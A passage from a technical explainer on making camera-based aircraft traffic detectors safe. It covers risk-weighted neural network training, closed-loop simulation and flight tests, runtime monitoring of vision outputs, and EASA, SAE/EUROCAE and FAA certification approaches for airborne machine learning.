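Suppose a miss leads to ten equally likely outcomes. In seven of them the aircraft pass at least 150 m apart vertically, and in the other three they pass 90, 50 and 10 m apart. The costs are seven zeros, 60, 100 and 140. The ordinary average is 30, while the CVaR for α = 0.8 is the average of the worst two, which is 120.

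### Training on the errors that matter

A state can be very dangerous even though detection makes no difference to it. Corso and colleagues therefore weight each state by the difference between the worst error and no error:

w(s) = max ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

For the detector, this is the risk after a miss minus the risk after a detection. The following numbers are invented, for two aircraft at the same altitude:

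| Time to loss of horizontal separation | Risk after a miss | Risk after a detection | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 42 | 40 | 2 |
| 8 s | 110 | 60 | 50 |
| 1 s | 145 | 144 | 1 |

To generate training data, they draw states at random and keep each with a probability proportional to its weight. In this example, they would keep every state at 8 seconds, but only 4% of those at 30 seconds and 2% of those at 1 second. They then place the two aircraft in X-Plane to match each kept state and record the image.

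Their second technique changes the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. In general form, it adds the risk of the current error to the ordinary loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × ρ(s, ε)

The constant λ sets how much the risk counts. A detector either reports an aircraft or doesn't, so a small change in the network usually has no effect on ε, and training can't tell which way to adjust it. Corso and colleagues get around this by using the network's confidence p̂ that an aircraft is present:

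ρ(s, p̂) = p̂ × ρ(s, 0) + (1 − p̂) × ρ(s, 1)

Raising p̂ by 0.1 lowers this term by a tenth of the state's weight, which is 5 for the state at 8 seconds and 0.2 for the one at 30 seconds. Training therefore favors raising confidence where a detection would help most.

### Results on the pendulum

Corso and colleagues first tried both techniques on a pendulum whose angle a network estimates from camera images. The direction of an error matters in this task. If the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side and the network estimates 0.4, the controller still pushes it back towards upright, but if the network estimates 0, the controller applies no torque and the pendulum keeps falling. Ordinary training penalises the two errors equally because both are 0.2 radians.

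They tested the loss term with 10,000 noisy training images and the risk-weighted data with only 50 training examples, trying five settings of α for each technique. The table gives the average number of steps, out of a maximum of 500, before the pendulum fell too far, with standard errors over five trials.

| | Loss term | Risk-weighted data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 234 ± 62 | 152 ± 89 |
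| Best setting of α | 492 ± 6 | 500 ± 0 |
| Worst setting of α | 391 ± 59 | 273 ± 65 |

The best settings made a very large difference, but the best of five results overstates what a developer should expect on a new problem. With the worst setting, the improvement from risk-weighted data is only about 1.1 times its standard error, so it could be chance. Corso and colleagues report that performance fell when α was too high. They suggest that a method that always assumes the worst outcome may find no state in which failure is preventable, so training does not reward accuracy in any state.

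### Results on the aircraft

In the aircraft experiment described earlier, with 1,000 encounters and three training runs per method, the risk-weighted data reduced NMACs by 33% and both techniques together by 37%. The loss term alone reduced them only slightly, so nearly all of the improvement came from the data. Corso and colleagues show the NMAC counts in a chart but don't give the numbers, so it is hard to judge how much the loss term adds. If ordinary training resulted in 500 NMACs, the data alone would reduce them to 335 and both techniques to 315. A difference of 20 encounters in 1,000 could easily come from variation between training runs.

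The improvement from the data is much larger, but the risk weights may not explain all of it. In the ordinary training images, the intruder had a random position and orientation in the camera's view. For the risk-weighted images, Corso and colleagues drew speeds and relative headings from the same ranges as in the test encounters, so these images showed intruders flying roughly towards the camera, as the test did. Training a detector on images with the same ranges of speeds and headings but without the risk weights would show how much the weights contribute.

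This study's NMAC limits, 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally, also differ from the usual 100 ft (30 m) and 500 ft (152 m), so its NMAC rates are not directly comparable with those from AVOIDDS. Climbing 30 m would take 3.8 seconds instead of the 6.25 seconds calculated earlier for 50 m.

The risk calculation leaves out systems that track an intruder over several images. It also divides the states into a grid, which would become too large for a problem with many more variables. It assumes a fixed avoidance logic, so a developer who changes the logic has to recalculate the risks. Corso and colleagues stress that the method doesn't guarantee safety and that detectors trained this way still need separate validation.

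The retrained detector also needs a new η. Its average recall may hardly change, as happened here, even if it detects more intruders at the critical distances. The distance curve may also not show all of the improvement, because the risk weights depend on altitude difference as well as time. A retrained detector could then be safer than one would infer from its η, and closed-loop simulation would reveal this.

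### Testing the actual network

Once η is inside the region, engineers run the real network in the closed-loop simulator on encounters and scenery not used in training. A thousand encounters at 50 images each take less than an hour and a half if the simulator renders ten images per second.

Suppose the worst corner of the box has a predicted failure probability of 0.16. If the network fails in 160 of the 1,000 encounters, the upper bound on its failure probability is about 0.18, well below γ. If it fails in 220, it still passes, but its failure rate of 0.22 is higher than the prediction for the worst corner. Something η leaves out is probably making the network less safe, and the engineers should find out what before accepting the detector.

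Stricter requirements take more encounters to verify. If the limit is a risk ratio of 0.025 and the network fails in 2% of would-be NMACs, it takes about 2,100 encounters to show with 95% confidence that the network meets the limit.

The final tests should use the computer that the aircraft will carry. A developer may shrink or convert a network to fit that computer, which can change what the network detects, and a slower computer gives the detector fewer chances to detect the intruder.

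Flight tests then check the simulator against real images and real aircraft motion, as described earlier for ACAS Xa. Ordinary flights are also the best way to measure false alarms. If the system triggers no unnecessary manoeuvres in 300 hours of representative flying, engineers can be 95% confident that it triggers fewer than one per 100 hours on average. A short flight would be enough to expose the problem in the earlier aircraft, where false alarms caused ten manoeuvres an hour.

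### Monitoring in flight

No set of tests covers every kind of weather and scenery, so the aircraft needs a way to recognise when it should not rely on its camera. A network's own confidence isn't enough, because it can be high even when the network is wrong about images unlike those in its training.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, check the network's output against known geometry. Their system works out an aircraft's position from the four corners of the runway ahead. The check adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty satellite signals:

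1. The network estimates where each corner is in the image and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate.
2. The software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit these estimates, given the corners' known locations on the ground.
3. It calculates where the corners should appear in the image from that position.
4. It divides each remaining difference by its standard deviation, adds up the squares, and rejects the result if the total is too large.

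Step 4 corrects for the position having been fitted to the same corners. The four corners supply eight coordinates, and fitting the position and orientation uses six, which leaves two to reveal an error. If the standard deviations are accurate, a limit of 5.99 on the total rejects 5% of good images. The printed algorithm reverses the final comparison and would reject the good images, but the text describes the check correctly.

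Valentin and colleagues tested the check on images from a public runway dataset. For ordinary predictions, the totals closely followed the theoretical distribution. They then simulated a fault they had seen in practice, in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. The totals for these faulty predictions were clearly separate from the ordinary ones. This is good evidence that the check catches large errors in locating one part of the runway, but they tested only this fault.

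The check depends on accurate standard deviations, and the network's were slightly too small. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20%. Without that correction, the 5.99 limit would reject about 12% of good images instead of 5%. The check is also weaker when the corner errors are correlated. If all four corners shift together in a way that matches another possible aircraft position, the total stays small and the check misses the error.

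The method is harder to apply to traffic because an intruder's size, position and speed usually aren't known, while a runway's dimensions are. Software could check whether successive detections form a plausible flight path or agree with radar. But these checks can't help when the detector misses an intruder, because there is no output to check.

A monitor for missed detections has to compare conditions such as haze, low sun or a dirty lens with those in the tests. Suppose a detector cannot detect other aircraft in 5% of flights, and the monitor recognises four-fifths of these. If the aircraft can then switch to radar or leave the area, it is unprotected in only 1% of flights. Without such a fallback, the warning does little good. Developers also have to count false warnings, because each one takes a working camera out of use.

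Monitoring continues after the system enters service. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a message whenever they instruct a crew to manoeuvre, and Katz and colleagues describe how researchers, operators and regulators collect these messages to find problems. For a camera system, such messages would reveal unnecessary manoeuvres but not missed intruders, because the system sends no message about an aircraft it fails to detect. Finding misses would require comparing the camera's detections with an independent record of the traffic, such as ground radar tracks.

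### What regulators ask for

Existing rules for aviation software rely on engineers being able to trace each line of code to a written requirement. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that this doesn't work for neural networks because nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements. The usual check that tests exercise all the code also becomes meaningless, because a single image can exercise the whole network. Certification therefore has to rely more on evidence about data and performance.

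Aviation standards assign each component an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Higher levels require more evidence.

EASA is writing general guidance first. Its concept papers ask developers for:

- performance measures and tests on independent data that represent real operations;
- a quantified limit on how much worse the network may do on new data;
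- evidence that the training and test data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled;
- evidence that converting the network for the aircraft's computer does not degrade it;
- explanations suited to engineers and to pilots, and recordings for later investigation.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and none at levels A or B. A developer also can't claim a lower level merely because the network is one part of a larger system.

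This guidance is still developing. EASA published a third version of the concept paper as a proposal on 3 June 2026, with ten weeks for comments (EASA, 2026). This version also covers reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. As part of its rulemaking, EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

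The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a development standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, the first edition will cover only networks that don't change after training, and only level C or below. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page had listed the end of 2026. Developers should treat these limits as provisional until the standard is published.

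The FAA is starting with individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its 2024 roadmap, which favours starting with low-risk uses and separates networks that are fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. Where existing rules don't fit, the FAA and the developer agree on the necessary evidence in an issue paper.

None of these documents mentions the safe region of the 2023 study, but it could have a place in each approach:

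| Approach | Main evidence | Where a safe region could fit |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept papers | Performance on independent data, data quality, robustness | Setting the performance targets and explaining why they are sufficient |
| ARP6983/ED-324 draft | System-level requirements, data quality, a controlled development process | The requirement that the system places on the network |
| FAA issue papers | Evidence agreed for each application | Part of the agreed method of showing compliance |

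A safe region wouldn't cover data quality, the detector's conversion to run on the aircraft's computer, or explanations for pilots, so a developer would need separate evidence for these.

### Has a learned traffic detector been certified?

None of these sources reports a certified traffic detector based on machine learning, though one may exist. The closest American example they describe is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how Collins can show compliance. The network is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, expected the first European approvals of machine learning by the end of 2025, but don't say that any would be for traffic detection.

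A traffic detector would be a much harder case. If a camera is an uncrewed aircraft's only protection against intruders without transponders, a safety assessment could well put it at level A or B, above the initial limits in Europe. A camera that only helps a pilot look for traffic could qualify for a lower level, so it seems more likely to be approved first.

ACAS X offers a partial precedent, because regulators accepted an optimised table of costs in place of hand-written rules. Its standard includes the decision logic as computer code, and each manufacturer implements the same logic and table. Camera manufacturers will train different networks on different data, so a standard can't prescribe a single network. It could instead specify the safe region, the method for measuring η and the final closed-loop tests, and let each manufacturer show that its network passes.
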